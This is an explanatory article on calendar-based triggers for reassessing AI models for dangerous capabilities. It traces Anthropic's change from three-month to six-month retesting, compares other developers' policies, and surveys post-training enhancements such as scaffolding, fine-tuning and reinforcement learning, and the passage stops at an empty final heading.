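# Calendar-time triggers for reassessing AI models after post-training improvements

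## What changes in a model after it has been tested

A calendar trigger requires an AI developer to reassess a model for dangerous capabilities after a set number of months, usually three or six, regardless of any change in measured training scale. Some developers include this rule in their safety policies because a large language model can become noticeably more capable in the months after they test it, even if nobody trains a new one.

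Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous body of text and other data through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on each other. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use. In post-training, developers train the base model further on much smaller sets of data or tasks (fine-tuning), often by reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and the training strengthens whatever scored well. They then surround the model with other software, including scaffolding (also called a harness), which lets the model plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,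 2026) describes these stages and the updates that continue after release. It also reports that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses "post-training enhancement" for any technique that improves a model after its initial training, whether or not it changes the weights. The term includes better prompts as well as fine-tuning, so it covers more than the post-training stage.

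### Six months in the life of one model

Suppose a company finishes pretraining a hypothetical model, Heron, in October, then post-trains it and tests it in January. Heron completes 20 of 50 exercises in breaking into practice computer networks. The company had decided beforehand that a score of 28 would require stronger safeguards, so it releases Heron without them.

In February engineers rewrite the standing instructions that Heron receives before every task. The new version requires a written plan and a check of each command's result, and Heron now completes 22 exercises. In April they fine-tune it on several thousand programming problems with answers a computer can check, raising its score to 25. In June they give it a web browser and a place to run code, plus a scaffold that stores notes, feeds error messages back to the model and starts a new attempt when one stalls. By July Heron completes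 29. Pretraining ended nine months earlier, and the company has not resumed it.

Only the April work changed the weights, and the change affects everyone who uses that version of Heron, whatever they type. The new instructions and the June tools changed how people use the model but left the weights alone. This difference matters a lot for tracking changes, because a company can log every change to the weights it holds but not every prompt and scaffold that outsiders write.

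Changes in how a model is used can have large effects on their own. In the experiments for *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and raised its mean score by 0.275 across 72 runs, to 0.912 with the best scaffold. Results also depend on how people work with the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recounts a trial in medical diagnosis in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial, the clinician and the model assessed each case separately before the model combined the two assessments, and accuracy rose to 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. *Deployment-Relevant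 Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a deployed system's behaviour as a function of its weights, its scaffolding and the context of use. Two clinics could run identical weights and get different behaviour if one adds a scaffold that makes the model ask about a patient's medications before it answers.

The division of work between a model's weights and its scaffolding changes over time. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that, for more capable models doing machine-learning engineering, hand-designed search trees and planner/executor splits improved little on a plain coding session and often did worse. The paper's hypothesis is that post-training already provides what scaffolding used to, such as deciding what to try next, recovering from a failed step and stopping at the right time. If that is right, some of what Heron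 gained from software in June would come from fine-tuning in a later model, which is still a change made after pretraining.

### What a passed test establishes

A dangerous capability assessment is a set of tests and judgements on whether a model could give serious help in causing a catastrophe. Developers measure it against a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which they say they will need stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (The company has since replaced that version; the latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July 2026.)

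Testers cannot find out whether a model would help an amateur build a weapon by letting one try, so they use indirect methods. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the common ones. A developer may compare the new model with an older one it has already judged safe. It may test the model for a skill, such as laboratory technique, if experts think a lack of that skill holds attackers back. Or it may have novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. Staff then infer the risk from the scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also describes relying on proxy tasks and adds that developers cannot in practice run evaluations constantly, which leaves gaps between tests.

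Test scores depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. For a full assessment under version 2.2, Anthropic committed to testing models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to considering what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It also committed to informally forecasting how much results would improve before the next full round. It would judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". That conclusion rests on both a measurement of what staff could get out of the model with the methods they had and a guess about the methods of the coming months.

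In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that testing can only give a lower bound on what a model can do. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure proves much less, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best method. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a class of software bug) in one benchmark's original test and 71%, on a single attempt, after another team put it in a new scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that a developer worried about misuse doesn't need to find the model's absolute ceiling, only to have testers who are better at drawing out its capabilities than any likely attacker. But attackers may be working six months after the test, with techniques that others have published since.

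People disagree about whether post-training teaches a model new skills or mostly extracts and amplifies abilities that the base model already has. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, defends the second view. It compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new chassis and engine and then find much of their speed during the year in aerodynamics and other systems. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Claude 3.6 and 3.7, where most of the improvements came from post-training. The essay concedes that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new. The dispute matters less to a tester than one might expect. Either Heron could already do the nine extra exercises in January and nobody had found out how to get it to do them, or it learned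 to do them later. In both cases, the January score was too low for July.

In January, the company's staff got Heron through 20 of 50 exercises using that month's weights and instructions, without giving it a browser. That result remains true in July, but customers no longer use that system. *Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends evaluating the deployed configuration, with its prompts, tools, memory and workflow specified, instead of the base model. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* similarly recommends repeating safeguard tests after further fine-tuning, after adding a tool, and when the model becomes part of a larger system. A company that extended this practice to capability tests would have tested Heron again in April and June.

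### Effective compute and the gains it leaves out

A full assessment takes weeks of skilled work, so a developer will not repeat it for every edited prompt and needs a rule for when a model has changed enough to reassess. One natural candidate is a rule based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because more compute has fairly reliably produced more capable models. But compute is a poor gauge by itself, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of it.

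Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used effective compute, which counts both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and defined it in a footnote. Effective compute has grown by a factor K when a new pretrained model does as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline model would have done with K times its training compute. Let C₀ be the training compute of the baseline, which is the last model to go through a full assessment, and let P(C) be the score that the scaling trend predicts for a model pretrained with compute C. If the new model scores p, then K is the solution to P(K × C₀) = p. A developer that doubles both training compute and algorithmic efficiency reaches K = 4, the level at which version 2.2 required a full assessment.

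Suppose that each doubling of pretraining compute would add 5 percentage points to Heron's score on the fifty exercises. Four times the compute is two doublings, so a new base model would trigger the rule with an improvement of 10 points, or five more exercises. Heron's score rose from 40% to 58%, and by the same trend, 18 points correspond to 2^(18/5), or about 12 times the compute. But Heron still has its January base model, so its pretrained score p has not changed and K is 1. A company that followed only the 4x rule would have no reason to test again, even though Heron has passed the score at which the company meant to strengthen its safeguards.

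This reading depends on the footnote. The main text of version 2.2 refers to a model that is notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains. A developer could in principle run such tests on Heron as it stands in July, including its tools, and convert the result into a multiple of compute. However, Anthropic defined the improvement as one from a pretrained model and planned to track it during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Under that plan, nothing that happened to Heron after October can affect K. Anthropic knew of this gap and set a calendar trigger alongside the 4x rule because it had no measure of the gains from fine-tuning and elicitation.

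### Who can add the gains

In the story so far, Heron's own developer made every improvement. This is the easy case for a safety policy because the developer knows when it fine-tunes a model or ships a new agent, has the tests and the staff to run them, and can commit to running them again by a certain date.

Customers can also improve the model through the developer's service. Some fine-tune a version of it on their own data, which changes the weights, while others leave the weights alone and build agents around it. A security firm that connects Heron to its in-house tools may end up with a more capable attacker than the developer tested, and the developer's promise to retest doesn't bind the firm. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the developer could still analyse customers' inputs and the model's outputs, and could stop a risky enhancement by restricting features or limiting access.

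The developer has no such control over people who have the weights, whether they stole them or the developer published them. These people can cheaply fine-tune the model and build whatever they like around it, out of the developer's sight. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning behind an enhancement typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, at a time when the compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so far more people can improve such a model than could train one. Anthropic warned in version 2.2 that a developer that releases weights may find it difficult or impossible to show that its safeguards against misuse hold, since fine-tuning probably makes them easy to remove. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* adds that, for openly released models, a developer can appoint a team to imitate a particular attacker but probably cannot find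 one to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. It proposes forecasting improvements and rerunning evaluations periodically as conditions change.

A developer's policy can therefore compel only the developer to retest. To allow for improvements that other people make, the policy has to set a safety buffer in advance, which is a gap between a model's tested ability and a capability threshold. Anthropic included such a buffer in version 2.2 in case someone modified a model through the company's fine-tuning products, or stole it, in the months after testing, and it admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. A later retest still helps somewhat, because a developer that tries the best public scaffolds on its own copy of Heron also learns roughly what outsiders can get from theirs. If the results are worrying, the developer can cut off a customer's access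 or add safeguards to its service, but neither measure affects a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer.

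## The calendar clauses and the reasons given for them

Only a few AI developers specify in their safety policies how many months may pass before a model is reassessed. Anthropic chose three months in September 2023 and changed it to six in October 2024. Its policy is the best guide to the purpose of these time limits because Anthropic published its reasons for the change and outsiders disputed them.

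### Every three months

Anthropic (2023) included the clause in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September. This version sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic promised to tighten security before training such a model and to add protections against misuse before deploying it.

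For this to work, Anthropic had to notice that a model was approaching ASL-3 before it got there. The company therefore committed to evaluating its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". It did not specify whether the three months ran from the start or the end of the previous tests, and this ambiguity caused problems a year later.

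It is a little odd that Anthropic needed the months at all. In version 1.0 it defined effective compute as roughly the compute that a model would have taken to train without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. By that definition a better fine-tuning method already raises effective compute, and enough of them would set off the 4x rule with no help from a calendar. The difficulty is in the measurement. Anthropic planned to track how capabilities scale, and its example of a measure was cross-entropy loss on a test set, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers pretrain with more compute. It doesn't move when an engineer connects the model to a web browser, and fine-tuning a model to finish programming tasks may even make it worse at predicting ordinary text. The three-month rule covered improvements that the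 loss could not register. (By version 2.0 Anthropic had narrowed the definition to improvements from a pretrained model, which at least made the division of labour between the two rules explicit.)

Anthropic did not argue for the clause separately in version 1.0, but the need for it follows from how the company defined the danger. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could do one of the dangerous things immediately or after post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost. Post-training meant the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of "at the time", including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering. A model's classification therefore depends on the date. Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, falls just short of ASL-3 in January with every technique its developer knows. In March somebody publishes a cheap fine-tuning method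 that would make it capable of one of the dangerous things. Heron is now an ASL-3 model, although its developer has not changed it, and the developer can find this out only by running the tests again with the new method.

Anthropic had the same worry about theft. It found the size of future post-training developments very hard to estimate, so it saw a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could survive and spread on its own after such developments.

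None of this explains why the interval was three months. The evaluation protocol doesn't derive it from a rate of improvement, and Anthropic had little to derive it from, since Davidson and colleagues did not publish their survey of post-training gains until December 2023. A quarter may simply have been convenient, as the staff member in charge of the policy also had to report to the board every quarter. Anthropic did expect in 2023 that its schedule would tighten over time. It wrote that more dangerous models might need more frequent tests, for example after every doubling of effective compute, or a larger safety buffer to allow for the pace of post-training advances.

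Anthropic also planned for a retest showing that a model already on sale could pass the ASL-3 evaluations and that earlier testers had failed to draw out its abilities. It would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing deployments for serious risks. It thought it would rarely have to withdraw the model altogether, because it had designed the evaluations to trigger slightly below the level of ability that worried it, and aimed for a 6x buffer in effective compute.

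Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) describes the practice after eight months. The company was retesting its most capable model every three months to account for fine-tuning improvements. The clause was broader, covering Anthropic's models without singling one out and mentioning tooling as well as fine-tuning. Testing only the most capable model makes sense if the others are weaker in every dangerous domain, but a smaller model with a very good scaffold could be stronger in one of them.

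The same post describes the kinds of tests involved. Question-and-answer sets were quick to run but might not reflect real-world risk. Trials that compared people using the model with people using a search engine took a long time and needed expert baselines, enough participants and careful statistics. Realistic virtual environments, in which the model acts on its own, took some of the most engineering work. Anthropic did not complain about the three-month interval in this post, but a team with a deadline every quarter will be tempted to use the quick tests.

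### Other companies' intervals

People usually cite Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, as setting tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If so, DeepMind used Anthropic's interval for post-training but allowed more growth in compute between tests.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as they stood that December. It was published by METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The interval no longer appears in the timing passage it quotes from version 3.0 of the DeepMind framework. DeepMind instead commits to a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. METR counts nine companies with some rule about when or how often to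 evaluate, but among the timing passages it quotes, only those from Anthropic, Naver and Microsoft give an interval in months.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. It suggested the amount of computing as an indicator of capability, because larger systems usually perform better. The numbers resemble DeepMind's, but Naver's quarterly evaluation is an ordinary periodic inspection, which would pick up post-training gains along with any other changes. Naver tied it to the risk of losing control of an AI system and did not mention fine-tuning or tools.

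Microsoft's purpose is much closer to Anthropic's. Its Frontier Governance Framework requires a "leading indicator assessment" at least twice a year for the models it covers, to see how much fine-tuning, tools and other post-training enhancements have added to their capabilities. Only models that demonstrate frontier capabilities in this screening go on to a deeper assessment, in which Microsoft rates their risk as low, medium, high or critical.

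Magic, a company that develops coding models, has a similar but weaker clause. A staff member must report to its board every quarter on how well its AI systems do on a set of coding benchmarks. Magic committed to a full system of dangerous capability evaluations only once its models passed a certain score.

The passage that METR quotes from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no interval for reassessment and relies on events to prompt it. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include enabling fine-tuning, adding significant features, and releasing an unexpectedly capable incremental update. OpenAI does recognize the problem that the calendar clauses address. Elsewhere in the framework, it describes any one-time elicitation as a lower bound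 on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving.

Heron shows where the two approaches differ. Under a rule based on events, the browser and the scaffold that the company added in June would probably count as significant new features, and the April fine-tuning would count as an update if the jump in scores surprised anybody. The new instructions in February and the cheap method that a stranger published in March would probably go unnoticed. Such a rule depends on the developer noticing an event and judging it important. A calendar trigger requires no such judgement, and it catches changes in the outside world that never appear in the developer's records. Its drawback is that it also requires a test when little has happened.

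### The change to six months

Anthropic replaced version 1.0 with version 2.0 on 15 October 2024, dividing the testing into a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. It would carry out the comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. A model could meet that description if its effective compute had increased 4x or if six months' worth "of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". Anthropic included better prompting and agent scaffolding among these methods. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment in other cases too.

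Anthropic measured the accumulation in months, explaining that it used "calendar time, since we do not yet have a metric" that would estimate the effect of the improvements more precisely. In a footnote, it called finding a way to include them in an overall metric an ongoing area of research.

Anthropic wanted to retest after a certain amount of improvement, but it could not measure that amount, so it used time as a substitute. Car manufacturers do something similar when they recommend a service every 10,000 miles or twelve months, whichever comes first. Mileage is the better guide to most kinds of wear, but brake fluid ages even in a parked car. A time limit works for brake fluid because it ages at a fairly predictable rate. Nobody has shown that prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve at a predictable rate, and a single good idea can bring several months' worth of progress in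 a week.

In an appendix to version 2.0, Anthropic estimated how fast AI had advanced overall between 2018 and 2024. It assumed that post-training enhancements multiplied effective compute by 3 each year, a figure it called an informal estimate. Evidently the company was willing to use this figure to describe the whole field but not to decide when to test a particular model. That seems reasonable, since an average over many models and years could be badly wrong about one of them.

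The missing metric explains why Anthropic used a calendar, but the company said it doubled the interval to give its teams more time for evaluations. In the changelog to version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that a three-month cadence had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. In the October 2024 entry on its public page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) listed ways it had fallen short of version 1.0, including finishing its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out. Teams had used the extra time to refine their elicitation, which Anthropic believed made the evaluations better. It said the new policy would clarify the ambiguous definition of the interval and extend it to six months so that staff would not have to rush this work.

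The three-day delay is by itself a weak reason for adding three months. A few days' grace would have solved the problem, as would a rule that the tests must begin by the deadline instead of ending by it. Version 2.0 moved in that direction by aiming for Anthropic to complete the tests and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. The delay is better evidence that the testers had too much to do.

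The complaint about workload is more convincing. If a thorough round of testing takes about a month, testing every three months takes up a third of the year, and testing every six months a sixth, before anybody designs a new evaluation or recruits participants for a trial. Anthropic also had good reason to want better tests. It admitted on the same page that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (keeping the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers).

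Anthropic had been blunter in its earlier report on Claude 3, where it wrote that it expected it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities, and that more fine-tuning and better prompting and scaffolding could increase them quite substantially. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, quotes the report in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, his response to version 2.0. By October 2024 the company was describing the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low, which Stein-Perlman did not believe. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revised policy then clarified in the comments that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it past them. Stein-Perlman agreed with the second point.

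This history supports giving testers more time, because a weak test stays weak even when it is run four times a year. It also counts against relying on each result for longer. When testers miss much of what a model can do, later prompts and scaffolds can bring out more, and the score goes out of date sooner. Anthropic's argument works only if the extra time improves elicitation enough to make up for a result that is three months older by the next test.

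Both of Anthropic's reasons are about its staff. The clause was there to track how much models improve after testing, but in explaining the change Anthropic did not claim that post-training progress had slowed since 2023, that six months of it was too little to matter, or that the old interval had been too cautious. It is reasonable to consider staff capacity when setting a testing interval. But the six-month figure mostly reflects how often Anthropic could test well, and it would be a mistake to treat it as an estimate of how long a test result stays valid.

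The company may also have been able to combine frequent tests with thorough ones. Version 1.0 already allowed it to test in stages, starting with something like a simple multiple-choice test and running harder evaluations only if the model did well. It could have kept a simple check every three months and run the full round every six. A check at the end of April would have shown Heron completing 25 exercises, three short of the 28 at which the company meant to strengthen its safeguards. That would have given the company about three months to prepare. With a six-month interval, the first retest comes in July, when Heron is already at 29. However, a simple check is useful only if its scores rise with the improvements that matter. Scores on exercises in breaking into computer networks probably would, but scores on a set of biology questions might barely change when a new scaffold makes a model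 much better at guiding someone through laboratory work.

### The argument over "routinely"

Stein-Perlman called the new text weaker than the original, partly because of the longer interval, although he thought six months seemed fine for the time being. He objected more to the word "routinely", which Anthropic used to describe its testing without specifying how often it would happen. The testing would start with preliminary assessments to see whether a comprehensive one was due. He wanted Anthropic to commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

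The Anthropic employee could not see the difference and replied that the policy already contained that commitment. A further comment, apparently by Stein-Perlman, gave a counterexample. Suppose Anthropic does a preliminary assessment every two months, and one falls five and a half months after the last comprehensive assessment. Six months have not passed and effective compute has not quadrupled, so no comprehensive assessment is required. The next preliminary assessment comes at seven and a half months, and the company discovers only then that a comprehensive one is due. If a company runs preliminary assessments every d months, the gap before a comprehensive assessment begins can approach 6 + d months. Anthropic never specified d, so the policy text sets no maximum gap.

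Another commenter thought the main purpose of the change was to specify when the tests start. Version 1.0 had seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round within three months of finishing the last. That is awkward when the company doesn't know in advance how long a round will take, and it had presumably led to the three-day delay. This commenter found the new arrangement very reasonable, but agreed that it no longer supported a promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

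Stein-Perlman was right about the wording. The target of a decision within about a month limits the damage somewhat, because a company that first looks at seven and a half months has already missed it. But Anthropic wrote that it should "ideally" meet this target, so the target isn't a firm limit either. Anthropic could easily have fixed the wording. Everyone in the exchange accepted that it intended an interval of no more than six months, so it would have given up nothing by writing that down. Microsoft's clause uses the words "at least every six months", although for a lighter test.

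It is less clear how much the loose wording mattered in practice. Stein-Perlman was not very worried that Anthropic would test too rarely, but he objected that outsiders could not easily establish what the company had promised or compare it with other companies' promises. He also wanted the policy to be adequate if another developer adopted it. Anthropic had invited that standard by describing its approach as "exportable" and saying it hoped other companies would use the policy as a prototype. A less careful company could adopt version 2.0 word for word and treat one preliminary assessment a year as routine.

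He also thought that as models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, people should be uncomfortable with a company releasing a model on the grounds that it had done evaluations within the past six months and had been outside the safety buffer then. He thought it would be better to test the final model before release, but conceded that this is expensive, delays the release and gives companies an incentive to rush the tests. Anthropic had reported much the same problem with its three-month deadline.

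The judgement that version 2.0 was weaker is fair as far as the calendar goes. In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic doubled the interval, made its upper limit unclear and dropped the fixed 6x buffer, a crude but certain check that was supposed to cover the time between tests. It also required more of each comprehensive assessment, including the realistic-attacker testing and the informal forecast of later gains that version 2.2 would keep. In principle, such a forecast could make up for a longer wait, because a team that expects a large improvement can treat the model as closer to the threshold than its score suggests. But Anthropic acknowledged that such forecasts were an open research question and that it would have to improve them before relying on them for judgements about risk.

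Anthropic revised the policy twice in the following year, with version 2.1 on 31 March 2025 and version 2.2 on 14 May 2025. Neither revision changed the six-month clause or removed the word "routinely". The clause remained until February 2026, when the company adopted version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's new commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

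## What counts as accumulated progress

The six-month clause in Anthropic's policy covered "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods", which a footnote to version 2.2 calls a broad category. The only other methods Anthropic named were prompting and agent scaffolding, and it did not exclude any.

Anthropic counted progress in calendar time, so six months' worth of methods meant whatever methods appeared in six months. Which methods count as progress therefore hardly affects when a reassessment is triggered. It matters more when a test is due and testers must choose which techniques to try, and when a developer changes a model and must decide whether the result is new enough to test right away or can wait for the next scheduled test.

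### Five types of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques available in 2023 into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data.

Tool use lets a model look up or compute things it would otherwise have to remember or work out unaided. For WebGPT, researchers gave GPT-3 a web browser, recorded people using it to answer questions, and fine-tuned the model on about 6,200 of these demonstrations. The model learned to look up answers and cite its sources. The benefit depends heavily on the tool and the task. Toolformer, a model that learned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, became much better at mathematics but not significantly better at translation.

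Prompting changes only the text the model receives. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few questions with worked solutions, and the model imitates them by writing out its own steps. Each new piece of text a language model produces depends on the text before it, so the model can use a written intermediate result in its next step. This helps most with problems that need several steps in a row, such as arithmetic. The technique requires no extra training, but the longer output can make the model up to ten times as expensive to run.

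AutoGPT, a popular program in the spring of 2023, is an example of scaffolding. It ran GPT-4 in a loop, prompting it to break a goal into smaller tasks, put them in order, save them to a memory and carry them out with access to the internet. On its own, GPT-4 takes in one text and returns another, but the loop kept it working towards the goal over many steps.

Solution choice works because a model that usually fails at a problem may succeed once in a hundred tries. In one experiment, researchers had a model attempt 7,500 mathematical word problems, then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions, and the researchers submitted the one that the copy rated highest. This improved the submitted answers without improving the individual attempts.

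The last type improves the data for fine-tuning. Another team had models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions in a Python interpreter, and fine-tuned the models on the ones that worked. The improved models could then write the next batch. This method works best where a computer can check the answers.

The types overlap. The WebGPT researchers also had their model write several answers and kept the one that a scoring model preferred, which is solution choice. Others fine-tuned a model on its own chains of thought, which turned a prompting method into a change in the weights. Anthropic didn't need to separate the types because it put them all under one clause. The survey also found that many enhancements become effective only once a model is large enough. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use tools. It may therefore be worth retrying a technique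 on this year's model even if it did nothing for last year's.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Davidson and colleagues wrote just before post-training changed a great deal. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, dates the new techniques to around September 2024, when researchers learned how to make good use of far more compute in post-training. This produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

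Developers train these models largely with reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that a model learns to imitate a fixed collection of text from other sources during pretraining, but learns from its own output during reinforcement learning. Reasoning models typically practise on mathematical and programming problems, where a program can check the final answers. The puzzle-writing experiment was an early use of a similar method on a much smaller scale.

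Such a model does better when it can use more computation on each answer. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes one example from Cursor, a company that makes a coding editor. Cursor trained the model to answer easy questions quickly and to keep thinking about hard ones until it finds a satisfying answer. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, Cursor also trained it to write a summary when it runs out of room and continue from there.

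It is unclear whether longer reasoning counts as accumulated progress when all that has changed is its price. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. Reasoning that only a rich company could afford in January might be within a small group's budget by July. The small group could then do more with the same model, but on a literal reading of Anthropic's clause this would not count, because nobody has invented a new elicitation method. Testers who reuse January's computing budget in July would miss the change.

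Anthropic's wording also implies that reinforcement learning is an elicitation method, which is debatable because researchers disagree about whether post-training can teach new skills. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the question with chess, where every move can be checked. The researchers pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move right. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the models play correct moves they already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

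The models became much more likely to solve a chess puzzle on the first attempt. But for the larger models, the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts hardly changed, and sometimes fell slightly. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, testers who sample many attempts could see much of what later training will make reliable, though they would still miss some of the hardest cases. This is only a hint, because chess puzzles differ greatly from laboratory work. Still, it is a good reason for testers to record rare successes as well as average scores.

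### How large fine-tuning has become

Pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, so it was reasonable to treat fine-tuning as a cheap addition to an expensive model. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would match it, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

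According to Epoch AI, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training because it was getting better returns there. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had, and competitors were pressing it to release something. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

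The comparison covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI does not know the exact figures. It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, counting experiments. It also notes that a developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and that it is unclear whether the large model's training should then count towards the smaller one's total. Even so, a rule based on raw training compute would have counted GPT-5 as a step backwards.

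Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, though Epoch AI doubted that the pace could continue for much more than a year. At least one company, Cursor, says it has passed that point. It reported in February 2026 that it had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor attributes 85% of that model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. The rest was used to pretrain Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

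These are a company's claims about its own products, and the 85% covers more than reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor first gave Kimi K2.5 further pretraining on a large set of code. Cursor also builds specialised coding models on an open base, so a company that develops a general model from scratch may divide its compute quite differently.

Findings differ on how best to divide the training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. For one of their small models, reinforcement learning's share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32%. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining keeps the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises and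 then falls. Both results come from simplified settings, and neither measures how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google divide their budgets.

The share also depends on whether one counts operations or money, and on which operations one includes. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less fully than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, each operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning, so a developer that did a third of its operations there would spend half its money there. *Thomson* (2026) reports on a model that its developers trained further in several stages. Following the EU's guidelines on general-purpose AI, they counted all the stages as training compute, including the work of 32 extra chips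 that ran a separate model to score the outputs during reinforcement learning. A developer that left out the scoring would report a smaller share for the same work.

Future developers may not have a separate post-training stage to measure. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual sequence of stages with a unified method. On puzzles like those in training, the unified method did better at small and large compute budgets, while the staged method was competitive at medium ones. If frontier developers adopted a similar method, a clause about progress after pretraining would have no obvious starting point.

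### Whose methods count

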